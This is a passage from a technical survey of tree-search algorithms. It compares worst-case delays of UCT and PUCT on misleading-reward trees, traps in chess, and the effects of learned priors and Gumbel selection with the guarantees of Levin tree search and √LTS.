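Orseau and Munos illustrate their bounds with numbers that do not all follow from the formulas. They give 2^1024 for polynomial UCT with D = 25 and 2^2048 for PUCT with D = 20 and c = 2. Both numbers appear to use natural logarithms in place of the formula's base-2 logarithms. A natural logarithm is about 30% smaller than the base-2 logarithm, so using it deducts too few levels for the doubling phase, and each level not deducted doubles the exponent.

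| Example | Printed | With base-2 logarithms | Recursion, step by step | Full scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial UCT, D = 25 | 2^1024 ≈ 10^308 | 2^16 = 65,536 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | about 10^2,800 |
| PUCT, D = 20, c = 2 | 2^2048 ≈ 10^616 | 2^256 ≈ 10^77 | 5 × 10^107 | about 10^820 |

The closed formula is far weaker than the recursion because it rounds the number of doubling levels and drops the factor in front. Its value of 65,536 is even lower than the 2²⁵, or 34 million, that doubling alone guarantees. The fourth column applies the stronger of the two inequalities at each level, and its figures are very sensitive to the starting value, m_(D−1). If m_(D−1) is 1 instead of 2, the figure for polynomial UCT falls from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10¹². At AlphaZero's speed, this reduces the time from eight million years to about one year.

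For UCT with D = 16, 2D² is 512 and the printed value is e^(e^25). Thirteen levels of doubling bring the count to 8,192, and the next level raises it to e^16, or about 8.9 million. The two levels after that give roughly e^17,000 and e^(e^17,000), so the final count is far above the printed value. Starting the doubling from 1 instead of the correct 2 puts the calculation one level behind, and it ends at about e^17,000, well below the printed value.

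All three printed values are thus correct as lower bounds, although the two in the table don't follow from the formula as stated. This doesn't affect the growth result, which is doubly exponential for polynomial UCT and PUCT and a tower of exponentials for UCT.

### An upper limit

These are lower limits for one family of trees, and another tree of the same depth might delay the search even more. For UCT, the delay can be no worse than a tower of exponentials. This follows from applying a lemma by Li and colleagues level by level. The lemma limits the wait at a single parent, and the two-child example used the same limit.

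The proof of the lemma is by contradiction. Suppose that while a parent goes from L to 2L visits, one of its children never has more than m. If L is at least exp(2m + ½), that child's bonus, and therefore its score, stays above 2. The search can choose another child only if its score is at least as high. Since the other child's average is at most 1, its bonus must be above 1, which requires its visit count to be below about 2 ln(2L). The search can therefore choose other children only a few times before their counts are too high. But it has to make L choices in this period, and when L is at least 1,156, two children cannot receive that many visits within this limit. The first child must therefore have had more than m visits by the end of the period.

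Li and colleagues then work upwards from the leaves. One visit is enough to see a leaf. By the lemma, 2,313 visits to a node just above the leaves are enough to reach both of its leaves. One level higher, about 10^2,010 visits are enough, and every further level adds another exponential. For a binary tree of depth D and any rewards between 0 and 1, UCT therefore reaches every leaf in a time of at most a tower of about D − 1 exponentials.

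The upper and lower limits are both towers of exponentials with height proportional to D. Their heights differ by the number of levels that the chain uses for doubling. For D = 20, the full calculation gives ten exponentials and the upper limit has 19. The numerical gap is immense, and the upper limit is not useful for shallow trees. At depth 5, it allows a tower of four exponentials, but the chain takes only 150 trajectories.

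The lemma covers only the logarithmic bonus, but the same argument works for the polynomial one. A neglected child with at most m visits has a bonus of at least 2 once its parent has had 16m² visits, so both children have more than m visits after at most 32m² parent visits. Repeating this over D levels gives an upper limit of about 2^(5 · 2^D). PUCT with a uniform prior also has a quadratic wait at each level. The delay under these two rules therefore grows doubly exponentially both on the chain and in the worst case.

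### How much depends on the assumptions

Assuming that the search tries the side branch first simplifies the derivation, but most programs don't do this. Painter and colleagues describe UCT as picking at random among untried actions. The first trajectory to reach v_(D−1) then has an even chance of going straight to v_D. If it does, the first trajectory to reach v_(D−2) has an even chance of going on to v_(D−1), and so on. Random choice therefore removes an average of one level from the bottom of the chain. For polynomial UCT and D = 20, half of all runs still take about 10^189 trajectories, a quarter take about 10^97 and an eighth about 10^51. One run in 64 finishes within about 100 million trajectories. The chance that the first trajectory finds v_D is about one in a million.

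Random rewards would not help much either. If each side branch gave noisy rewards with the same means, the noise could change some early choices, while the errors in the averages are still larger than the 0.05 gap between neighbouring branches. This effect would fade as visits accumulate, and noise in the side branches would not reveal the reward at v_D. The fixed rewards in the chain mainly show that the delay doesn't depend on bad luck.

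Remembering finished leaves matters much more. If each side branch were a single terminal state, a program that never returned to a finished state would try each of the D side branches once and reach v_D on trajectory D + 1. In the 2007 version, the side branches are finite subtrees and the whole tree has 2^D leaves, so a program that skipped finished leaves would find v_D after at most 2^D trajectories. Orseau and Munos use an infinite tree, which rules this out but also makes their result irrelevant to small trees with fixed rewards if the program records finished leaves.

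The delay can also occur when the best node is not at the end of the path. Orseau and colleagues consider a best node at depth D in the side branch halfway down, where the reward is ½. An MCTS program may still need time doubly exponential in the depth of that side branch before reaching it. If the best node is in the first side branch, the early rewards lead the program toward it, but the program still has to visit at least 2^D nodes to find it. √LTS needs at most (D + 1) · 2^D node visits both in the original chain and in this last case.

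For PUCT, the most important assumption is the uniform prior. The search initially divides its visits roughly in proportion to the prior, so the doubling at each level comes from the prior of ½ on each action. If a policy instead gives the correct action a prior of 0.9 at every node on the path, the first-hit time for c_puct = 2 and D = 20 falls from 10^2,940 to about 250 trajectories, even though all the misleading rewards remain.

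## Traps in board games, and what learned policies and values change

Two-player games contain traps similar to the artificial D-chain tree. A move can look good because most replies to it are harmless, even though one precise sequence of replies refutes it. The refutation corresponds to the D-chain's hidden best leaf, and the search has to find it when choosing the opponent's moves.

### Shallow traps in chess

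Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, looked for such moves in chess. They define a player as at risk if some available move would let the opponent force a win within k moves, and they call the position after that move a level-k search trap. In their experiments, k counts the moves of both sides, so in a level-3 trap the opponent moves, the player replies and the opponent wins. Minimax, which examines every move to a fixed depth and assumes best play by both sides, detects a level-k trap by searching to depth k + 1.

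Such traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined 200 grandmaster games and 200 semi-random games, in which a third of the moves were random and the rest followed GNU Chess's heuristic. After 47 moves, counting both sides, about 12% of the grandmaster positions and 15% of the semi-random ones had a trap of level 5 or less. They considered such abrupt losses highly unlikely in Go, where total territory decides the game.

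They then gave UCT as many nodes as minimax needed to find the trap, with an exploration constant of 0.4, which had worked best. On a scale where −1 is a certain loss, UCT arrived at these values for one board per level:

| Trap | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
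| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

The correct value of each trap move is −1. At levels 5 and 7, UCT rated the losing move within 0.01 of its favourite.

Too few visits to the trap move could explain this, so Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT in the trap position and let it search up to ten times as many nodes as minimax. The estimate soon fell to −1 at level 3 but stayed above −0.15 at level 5. At level 7, some runs found the forced win after about five times minimax's effort, and others missed it. UCT spent nearly 70% of its time below depth 5 in the level-5 trap and nearly 95% below depth 7 in the level-7 trap, so it mostly examined positions that a player who saw the win would never reach.

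A forced win is also harder to find than a single leaf, because the opponent needs a winning answer to every reply. With 30 legal moves per position, the smallest proof of a level-3 trap contains 30 final positions. A level-5 trap needs 900, and a level-7 trap needs 27,000. Until the search has found most of these positions, the average value of the winning first move does not stand out from those of other moves.

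Shallow traps are not always a problem for MCTS. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) describes a failed attempt to construct a trap position in the board game Breakthrough that would show the benefit of adding minimax values to MCTS. MCTS could handle the traps if its simulated games always took an immediate win, blocked an immediate loss and preferred good captures. MCTS-Solver, a variant that records proven wins and losses instead of averaging them, could also handle them.

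None of these programs used neural networks. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) point out in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* that attempts to repeat UCT's success in Go had, at the time, failed in chess.

### When more search makes decisions worse

When UCT faces a trap, more search eventually helps. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) studies a different failure, in which UCT chooses well with a small search budget and worse with a larger one. Researchers first discovered this effect, called lookahead pathology, in minimax search in the 1980s.

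Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on random games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player is winning, one move is certain to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0, every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at γ = 1, only one does.

To find realistic rates, researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to judge every move in samples of about 20,000 positions. In 40–50% of the positions, the rate was above 0.9, meaning that more than nine-tenths of the alternative moves changed the result. Later in the game, most positions were either very forgiving (a rate below 0.1) or very unforgiving (above 0.9).

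For each setting, they generated 500 games of depth 50 and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations. They divided the share of correct decisions by the share after 10 iterations, so a result below 1 means that extra search made decisions worse. At γ = 1, this happened with every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluation method they tried. At γ = 0.9, the effect appeared mainly with many moves per position and large exploration constants, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared.

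The cause is the averaging. Just below the root, the right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one. Further down, both subtrees contain a mixture of won and lost positions, and the mixtures become more alike with depth. If b is the number of moves per position, the formulas of Nguyen and Ramanujan imply that each level multiplies the difference by

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b).

With ten moves per position, the share of won positions ten levels down differs between the two moves by 0.005 at γ = 0.5, by 3 × 10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.9 and by 10⁻⁹ at γ = 1. A search that spreads widely has most of its nodes at the deepest levels, so its averages for the two moves become almost equal, even if it evaluates every node perfectly.

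Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens at γ = 1 when the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)) for a budget of N. For N = 1,000, that is about 8,500, which no one would use. The experiments are stronger evidence because the effect appeared at much lower constants.

In the D-chain, the search misses one good leaf among many poor ones, whereas in these games both players have exponentially many winning leaves and the search finds plenty of them. A larger exploration bonus shortens the delay in the D-chain but makes lookahead pathology worse. Minimax with alpha-beta also deteriorated, particularly at γ ≥ 0.7, so unforgiving games are a problem for other searches too. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether UCT deteriorates in this way in real games.

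### What a learned prior does to the delay

The two-child condition for PUCT implies that the search returns to a branch with prior P after K misses only once the parent has at least (αK / (c_puct · P))² visits. The delay is therefore proportional to 1/P², so lowering the prior from 0.5 to 0.01 makes it 2,500 times longer. With α = 0.5, K = 1,000 and c_puct = 2, the delay grows from 250,000 visits to 625 million.

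Raising the prior from 0.5 to nearly 1 at this one node only divides the delay by four. A good policy helps mainly by reducing K, because it also guides the search below that node. Take the earlier tree with a misleading reward of 0.5 beside the root and the best node at depth 20, and suppose the policy gives the right move the same prior at every step:

| Prior of the right move | Visits the branch needs | Total trajectories, at least |
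|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 524,288 | 69 billion |
| 0.1 | 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10³⁸ |

The value network matters just as much. It scores each new node immediately, so the search may detect the reward before reaching it. If the prior is uniform but the network detects the reward ten levels in advance, K falls by a factor of 2¹⁰ and the delay by a factor of 2²⁰, from 69 billion trajectories to about 66,000. Even a rough estimate helps. If the network rates the positions leading to the reward at 0.4 instead of 0, the gap to the misleading reward shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, and the delay becomes 25 times shorter. But a network that wrongly rates the correct line as lost adds another misleading signal.

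### When PUCT first tries a move

If the prior is low enough, a move may not get even one visit. With n = 0, its bonus is c_puct · P · √N. Let Δ be the difference between the leading move's average and the value that the program assigns to an untried move. The first visit requires a bonus of at least Δ, so

N ≥ (Δ / (c_puct · P))².

For Δ = 0.5 and c_puct = 1.25, this gives:

| Prior | Parent visits before the first try |
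|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 |
| 0.001 | 160,000 |
| 0.0001 | 16 million |

AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in its training games, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. With that budget, a move at the root needs a prior of at least 1.4% to get a single visit. The threshold is higher deeper in the tree, where refutations lie. In a position that receives 50 of the 800 visits, an untried reply needs a prior of about 5.7%.

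Letting c_puct grow during the search helps only with large budgets. If it starts at 1.25 and follows the schedule in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, a move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit after about 43,000 parent visits, compared with 160,000 if c_puct stays at 1.25.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used language models to write and improve search programs. They observe that standard PUCT needs an impractical number of simulations to try a refutation with a prior close to zero. One of the evolved programs perturbs the priors and changes the starting value of untried moves as the search proceeds.

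### The value of an untried move

The starting value of untried moves, known as first-play urgency, determines Δ. Descriptions of AlphaZero's choice differ. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives it as zero on a scale from 0 to 1, which treats an untried move as a loss. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes AlphaGo's value as zero on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be a draw. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) traces the confusion to the early AlphaZero papers, which described network outputs between −1 and 1 but assumed a scale from 0 to 1 for the starting value. Several of AlphaZero's creators co-wrote the 2022 paper, so its version is probably right.

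When the Crazyhouse program counted untried moves as draws, it explored far too much in bad positions, because every untried move looked better than the moves it had examined. If untried moves are counted as losses, the search may explore too little and concentrate on the first acceptable move.

Other programs give untried moves a value in between. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced the Go program KataGo, which starts an untried move at the parent's average minus 0.2 · √(total prior of the moves already tried). Suppose wins count as 1 and losses as −1, and the parent and the leading move both average 0. With KataGo's c_puct of 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.001 then gets its first visit after at most about 33,000 parent visits, compared with 826,000 if untried moves count as losses. The program ELF uses the best average among the moves already tried.

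This setting can apply at every node, so it can make the search try a low-prior reply sooner, even deep in the tree. But it affects only a move's first visit. Suppose a move has a prior of 0.001 and its first evaluation is 0.5 below the leader's. With c_puct = 1.25, the move gets its second visit only after the parent has had 640,000 visits, whatever the starting value was. One visit is enough if the value network evaluates the move correctly right away. A sacrifice whose benefit appears five moves later may need many more.

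### Noise at the root

AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root in its training games. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's method, draws 10% of each root prior in training from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.12 (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). This distribution usually concentrates most of the noise on a few moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, the noise adds more than 0.01 to a given move's prior in about one search in ten, and less than 0.0001 in half of all searches.

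The noise can therefore occasionally lead the search to explore a dismissed root move more thoroughly, but it cannot directly reveal the opponent's dismissed reply one level below. It can help there only through training, if the position where the opponent chooses that reply later becomes the root of another search. The noise may then lead that search to the reply, and the network can learn to give it a higher prior.

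Leela's training search also gives untried root moves the value of a certain win, so it evaluates every root move at least once. In match play, Leela uses neither this setting nor the noise, but it softens the policy at every node by raising each prior to the power 1/1.359 and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If one move has a prior of 97.1% and 29 others have 0.1% each, each of the smaller priors rises to about 0.54%, making the wait for a first visit about 29 times shorter.

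### Gumbel selection

Danihelka and colleagues replaced the noise and the PUCT rule at the root with a method for small budgets, where search can do worse than sampling a move from the policy. In their example, three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. A search with two visits that tries the two most probable moves ends with a value of 0, while sampling from the policy gives an average value of 0.2.

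The new method adds a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each prior and keeps the m moves with the highest sums. This is equivalent to sampling m moves from the policy without replacement. In the example, two draws include the third move 49% of the time.

A procedure called Sequential Halving then divides the simulation budget into equal phases and discards half of the remaining moves after each. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, there are four phases, and the first gives each move about three visits. The program ranks the moves by the sum of the logarithm of the prior, the same Gumbel number, and the move's average value multiplied by a factor. That factor is 50 plus the visit count of the most visited move. After three visits each, an advantage of 0.13 in value outweighs the difference between priors of 0.97 and 0.001.

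In the position where one move has a probability of 97.1% and the other 29 have 0.1% each, each unlikely move has a 52% chance of being among the 16. PUCT with c_puct = 1.25 and a gap of 0.5 would try none of them in 200 simulations. In Go, with one move at 63.9% and 361 at 0.1% each, the chance falls to about 4%.

Gumbel selection can thus search a root move to which the policy gives a low probability. But if a move that looks bad at first, such as a sacrifice, has one of the worst scores after three visits, the program discards it for the rest of that search, whereas PUCT would eventually return to it.

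The basic version keeps AlphaZero's rule below the root. A second version, Full Gumbel, also changes the rule at those inner nodes. It computes an improved policy from the priors and the averages, and always picks the move whose share of the visits is furthest below its share in that policy. An untried move starts at roughly the position's own estimated value rather than at a loss. With two moves, an untried move with a prior of 0.001 would get its first visit after about 500 parent visits if that estimate matches the leader's average. But if the visit returns a value 0.5 below the leader's average, the improved policy multiplies the move's weight by about e⁻²⁷⁵. The search then won't return to the move while the gap lasts, so a misleading reward can keep the search away from it permanently.

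In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned with two. With 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero in full-size Go and performed at AlphaZero's level in chess. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) improved Gumbel AlphaZero by giving less weight to uncertain value estimates. Its derivation assumes that the errors in those estimates average zero, which is false in a trap because the errors are all in the same direction.

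### Leela on puzzles its policy gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues provide the most direct recent test of how well search corrects a policy. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the correct move appeared in the intermediate layers of Leela's network but was not the final policy's first choice. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the policy usually preferred a quiet move. They then ran the whole engine with its default settings:

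| Nodes searched | Puzzles with the correct first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The search corrects most of these errors quickly, as the formulas suggest. The policy gave the correct move a median prior of 0.159, high enough for the search to visit it almost immediately. The value network was also rarely misleading. In 97% of the puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the policy's choice.

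The remaining failures look more like the two-child example. Leela's training search, which stopped after a median of 861 visits, missed the solution in 49 puzzles. It had tried every root move at least once, but in most of the 49 the value network rated the position after the solution move as losing, so the search visited it few times. Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all of them.

These puzzles are also milder than a D-chain. Sandmann and colleagues included a puzzle only if the policy gave each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50%, so the policy erred only on the first move. The long delays in the D-chain come from errors at many successive moves.

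### What strong play leaves untested

AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish is good evidence that learned policies and values, combined with enough search, overcome most of the traps that matter between strong players. This is an obvious objection to taking the worst case seriously. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, drew 72 and lost none in chess, where Ramanujan and colleagues had found many traps and UCT had done badly. At 80,000 positions per second and a minute per move, AlphaZero could examine 4.8 million positions, enough to try a root move with a prior as low as 0.02%.

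It is weaker evidence about PUCT itself. Danihelka and colleagues note that Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and that all the top-rated classical engines soon replaced their evaluation functions with neural networks. Good learned values evidently help other search methods too. A match also samples only the positions the two players reach, and a program can win without always playing the best move.

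*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solvers. The standard version chose a best move 78.5% of the time in Connect Four. In Chomp, where players take turns removing part of a grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses, it did so 60.9% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board. All 60 games in each setting contained at least one mistake. The Connect Four solver scores faster wins higher, so some of the mismatches there may still have been winning moves. In Chomp, a mismatch in a winning position turns it into a losing one.

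Kong and colleagues then trained the policy with extra hints from the solver and left the search unchanged. The program now played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 Chomp board and 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board. In Connect Four, the share of best moves rose only to 84.9%. With the same search rule and budget, the results depended heavily on what the policy had learned, and it had not learned enough from ordinary self-play.

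Networks do not always learn everything that search finds during training. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) tested this by adding a tactical prior at the root of AlphaZero's search to steer it towards answering forced threats. When the prior was removed after training, networks trained with it answered 26.3% of the threats in 9×9 Gomoku and 33.8% in Go, compared with 13.8% and 0.6% for networks trained without it. When the prior was switched back on, the networks trained with it answered nearly all the threats. A search that relies only on the networks' own priors can therefore still overlook a forced reply.

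## Breadth-first search, Levin tree search and √LTS

UCT and PUCT can neglect a branch for a very long time because their scores depend on average rewards. Breadth-first search, Levin tree search (LTS) and √LTS (pronounced "root-LTS") don't use averages, and each has an upper limit on the number of nodes it visits before reaching a given node.

The figures for these methods are in node visits, while those for UCT and PUCT are in trajectories. A trajectory usually adds one new node to the tree, so the two units are roughly comparable.

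### Breadth-first search

The time breadth-first search takes on the D-chain depends on the side branches. Orseau and Munos first define each side branch as a single terminal state. The tree then has two nodes at each depth below the root and 2D + 1 nodes in total, or 41 for D = 20. If the side branches continue as full binary trees, there are 2^(D+1) − 1 nodes down to depth D, or about 2.1 million for D = 20.

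Breadth-first search ignores rewards, so in the worst case it visits the best node last among the nodes at that depth. But it also gains nothing from helpful rewards. Suppose that in a binary tree of depth 20, each node on the path to the best leaf has a higher reward than its sibling. A search that looked at both children and always followed the higher reward would reach the leaf after visiting 41 nodes, but breadth-first search might visit all 2.1 million.

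*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a set of Atari games for testing AI programs and used them to test a breadth-first planner. The planner built a tree up to a node limit and chose the branch with the highest discounted sum of rewards. In many games this was enough to collect immediate rewards and avoid dying, "but little else". The Atari joystick has 18 actions, so a full tree has more than 100,000 nodes at depth 4 alone.

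Pruning can make breadth-first search go much deeper. *Planning for Novelty* (2021) describes IW(1), a breadth-first search that discards every state containing nothing new. In Atari, a state is new if one of the console's 128 bytes of memory has a value that byte has not had earlier in the search. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the search keeps at most 32,768 states. IW(1) did better than UCT in 31 of 54 games and worse in 19. Misleading rewards can't affect this pruning, but the pruning can make the best reward unreachable if the only route to it passes through a state that merely combines familiar values in a new way.

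### Levin tree search

LTS replaces the fixed order of breadth-first search with one that depends on a policy. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted it from a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. The search keeps a queue of nodes whose parents it has already visited, and always visits the one with the lowest cost:

cost(n) = d(n) / π(n).

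Here d(n) is the depth of node n, and π(n) is the probability of its path, the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions from the root to n.

Suppose a policy always gives the left action a probability of 0.9 and the right action 0.1. Depth divided by path probability is 5/0.9⁵ = 8.5 for the node five steps to the left and 11.3 for the node six steps to the left. It is 1/0.1 = 10 for the root's right child, so LTS visits that child between the two left nodes.

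The formula includes the depth because a search that used only the probability could follow one path forever. Suppose one child of the root has a probability of ½ and leads to an infinite chain in which every node has a single child. Every node in the chain then has a path probability of ½. A search that always visited the most probable node would follow the chain forever and never visit a node with a path probability of ¼. With the depth included, the formula gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on for the chain's nodes. It gives 8 for a node at depth 2 with a path probability of ¼, so the search visits that node after at most four nodes of the chain.

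LTS reaches any node n* within 1 + d(n*)/π(n*) visits. The proof is short:

- Let c be the cost of n*. Costs rise from parent to child, so every node that LTS visits before n* costs at most c. Together with n*, these nodes form a tree.
- Apart from the root, this tree has at most as many nodes as the depths of its leaves add up to, because a leaf at depth d has d nodes on its path below the root.
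- The depth of a leaf is its path probability times its cost, and therefore at most its path probability times c.
- The path probabilities of the leaves add up to at most 1, because each node divides its probability among its children. The depths therefore add up to at most c.

With a uniform policy in a binary tree, a node at depth d costs d · 2^d. All nodes at the same depth cost the same, and deeper nodes cost more, so LTS becomes breadth-first search. (If some nodes have more children than others at the same depth, the order can differ.)

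The limit for depth 20 is then 21 million visits, ten times the number of nodes. The proof counts the ancestors of each leaf separately, so it counts nodes near the root many times. The 2024 √LTS paper by Orseau and colleagues removed most of this double counting by using a different cost, the sum of 1/π over all nodes on the path, including the root. For the same tree this gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰, which is exactly the number of nodes. The figures below use this version.

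### When the policy is wrong

LTS ignores rewards, so only the policy can mislead it. The next table uses a binary tree with the best node at depth 20 and a policy that gives the right action the same probability at every step. The PUCT figures come from the earlier case with a misleading reward of 0.5 beside the root.

| Probability of the right action | LTS, at most | PUCT, at least |
|---|---|---|
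| 0.9 | 73 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 million | 69 billion |
| 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 6 × 10³⁸ |

LTS is also impractically slow when the policy is wrong at every step. But the LTS limit is proportional to 1/P, where P is the probability of the right action at any one step, while the PUCT delay is proportional to 1/P². Lowering that probability at the root from 0.5 to 0.01 therefore makes the LTS limit 50 times higher and the PUCT delay 2,500 times longer.

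LTS would never visit a node with a probability of zero, so Orseau and colleagues (2018) suggest mixing the policy with a uniform one. Averaging the two path probabilities gives every node at least half the probability that either policy alone would give it, so LTS takes at most about twice as long as with the better of the two. In the tree above, this raises the limit for the good policy from 73 to 146 visits but lowers it for the bad policy from 10²⁰ to 4.2 million. In a full binary tree, LTS with this mixture takes at most about twice as long as breadth-first search, however bad the policy is.

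A program can also mix the probabilities at each step, for instance by replacing 1% of the policy's probability with a uniform distribution over actions. This suits a policy that is usually right but occasionally gives a necessary action almost no probability.

### Sokoban and other puzzles

In the 2018 experiments, Orseau and colleagues used 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The policy was a neural network that solved about 65% of levels when it sampled a single sequence of moves.

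They compared LTS with a second new algorithm, LubyTS, which samples whole sequences of moves from the policy. LubyTS limits the lengths of these sequences to 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, or to multiples of these numbers. They also compared LTS with LAMA, a standard planner that uses estimates of the distance to the goal.

| Search | Levels solved | Total node expansions |
|---|---|---|
| LTS, uniform policy, at most 100,000 per level | 88 | 94.4 million |
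| LubyTS, 512 samples per level | 884 | 11.5 million |
| LTS, learned policy | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| LTS, learned policy with 1% uniform choice | 1,000 | 5.0 million |
| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

LTS beat LAMA on most levels but needed a very large number of expansions on a few. On 998 of the 1,000 levels, it needed about 2.7 million expansions in total, compared with 3.1 million for LAMA. The other two levels account for well over half of all its expansions. The network had learned only from levels that it could solve by sampling a single sequence, and its policy probably gave poor guidance on the hardest ones.

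LubyTS is better suited than LTS to problems with many solutions, because the limit on its number of expansions depends on the solutions' combined probability. If half of all nodes at depth d are solutions, LubyTS finds one after a number of expansions roughly proportional to d log d, while LTS with a uniform policy needs at least 2^d. With a single solution, LubyTS can be slower than LTS by a factor of about d².

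The paper also mentions an earlier MCTS program that solved 87% of similar levels with roughly 30 million expansions. That program had to commit to a move after every 500 expansions, whereas LTS could finish its search before making any move, so the comparison is weak evidence about the search rules themselves.

*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) showed how much LTS depends on its policy. The policy was trained to minimise the LTS limit, d/π, on solutions found so far. In the 24-tile sliding puzzle, LTS had solved fewer than 1% of the test problems with an earlier neural network trained for the same objective. With the paper's simpler model, which combines predictions from small patterns on the board, it solved all of them with an average of 5,667 expansions. On Rubik's cube, LTS with this type of model averaged 498 expansions, but its solutions averaged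 82 moves, about four times as long as those from a program designed to find short solutions.

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the 2018 cost to trees of reasoning steps, with a language model supplying the policy.

### Signals that LTS cannot use

Ignoring rewards is a serious handicap when intermediate results contain good information. In the 2024 paper, Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with a binary tree of depth 100 and a single solution among its 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. At depth 50 there are 1,000 nodes they call clues, and the solution lies below one of them. The search can detect a clue only by reaching it.

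A simple method is to find all 1,000 clues with breadth-first search and then start a new breadth-first search below each one. This takes at most about 1,001 · 2⁵¹ visits, or about 2 × 10¹⁸. LTS needs at least 2⁹⁹ visits, or about 6 × 10²⁹, even with the best possible policy.

A clue helps LTS little because the policy's probabilities at each node can add up to at most 1. Without a clue, each of two children gets ½. In response to a clue, the policy can at most raise that child's probability to 1, which doubles the probability of everything below it. But in a binary tree, each extra level halves the probability, so the clue makes up for only one of the 50 remaining levels. LTS still has to visit almost every node at the depths above the solution, including those below the many nodes that are not clues.

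MCTS has the opposite problem. If the clues came with rewards, it would respond strongly to them, but 999 of them are misleading, and it could spend most of its time searching below the first one it found.

### How √LTS divides its effort

√LTS in effect does what the simple method does, but without a separate phase for finding the clues. A function called the rerooter gives each node a weight when the search visits it, and √LTS starts an LTS at every visited node whose weight is not zero. It divides its effort among these searches. The weight can depend on any information available at that point, such as a reward, a clue or an estimate of the distance to the goal.

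The limit on its running time comes from a general fact about sharing time. If a program gets a quarter of a processor's time, it finishes a 1,000-step task after about 4,000 steps in total, whatever the other programs do.

√LTS achieves the same division with a single queue. The cost of a node n is

c(n) = the smallest value, over all ancestors a of n, of S(a, n) / w(a),

where w(a) is the weight of the ancestor and S(a, n) is the LTS cost of getting from a to n. To calculate S, the program adds up 1/π for every node on the path below a, with probabilities measured from a instead of from the root. In a binary tree with a uniform policy, a node k levels below a has S = 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 2.

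Suppose the root has a weight of 1 and the search finds a clue, also with a weight of 1, at depth 10. The clue has a cost of 2,046, and the other nodes in the queue have at least that cost. The clue's children have a cost of only 2, because their cost can be calculated from the clue instead of the root. The search therefore stays below the clue until the costs there also reach 2,046, ten levels further down. After that, it divides its visits about equally between the search from the root and the search from the clue.

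To state the guarantee, choose any set of nodes a₁, a₂, …, a_m on the path to n*, starting with the root and ending with n* itself. Let L_i be the LTS limit for getting from a_i to a_(i+1), let w_i be the weight of a_i, and let W be the total weight of all nodes visited before n*. The number of visits T needed to reach n* is then

T ≤ the largest value of (W / w_i) · L_i.

Each stretch from a_i to a_(i+1) is a subtask, and the limit depends only on the hardest subtask after weighting. The algorithm doesn't need to be given the nodes a_i, because the limit holds for every possible choice of them, including the best one.

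In LTS, by contrast, the difficulties of the subtasks multiply. If the best node is at depth 30 in a binary tree, LTS with a uniform policy may need 2³¹ visits, about 2.1 billion. If the root and the node at depth 10 on the path to the best node each have a weight of 1 and all other nodes have 0, the harder subtask spans 20 levels and √LTS needs at most 4.2 million visits. If the node at depth 20 on that path also has a weight of 1, each subtask spans ten levels and √LTS needs at most 3 · 2,047 = 6,141 visits. This is close to the number of subtasks times the cube root of the LTS figure, which is why the name has a root sign.

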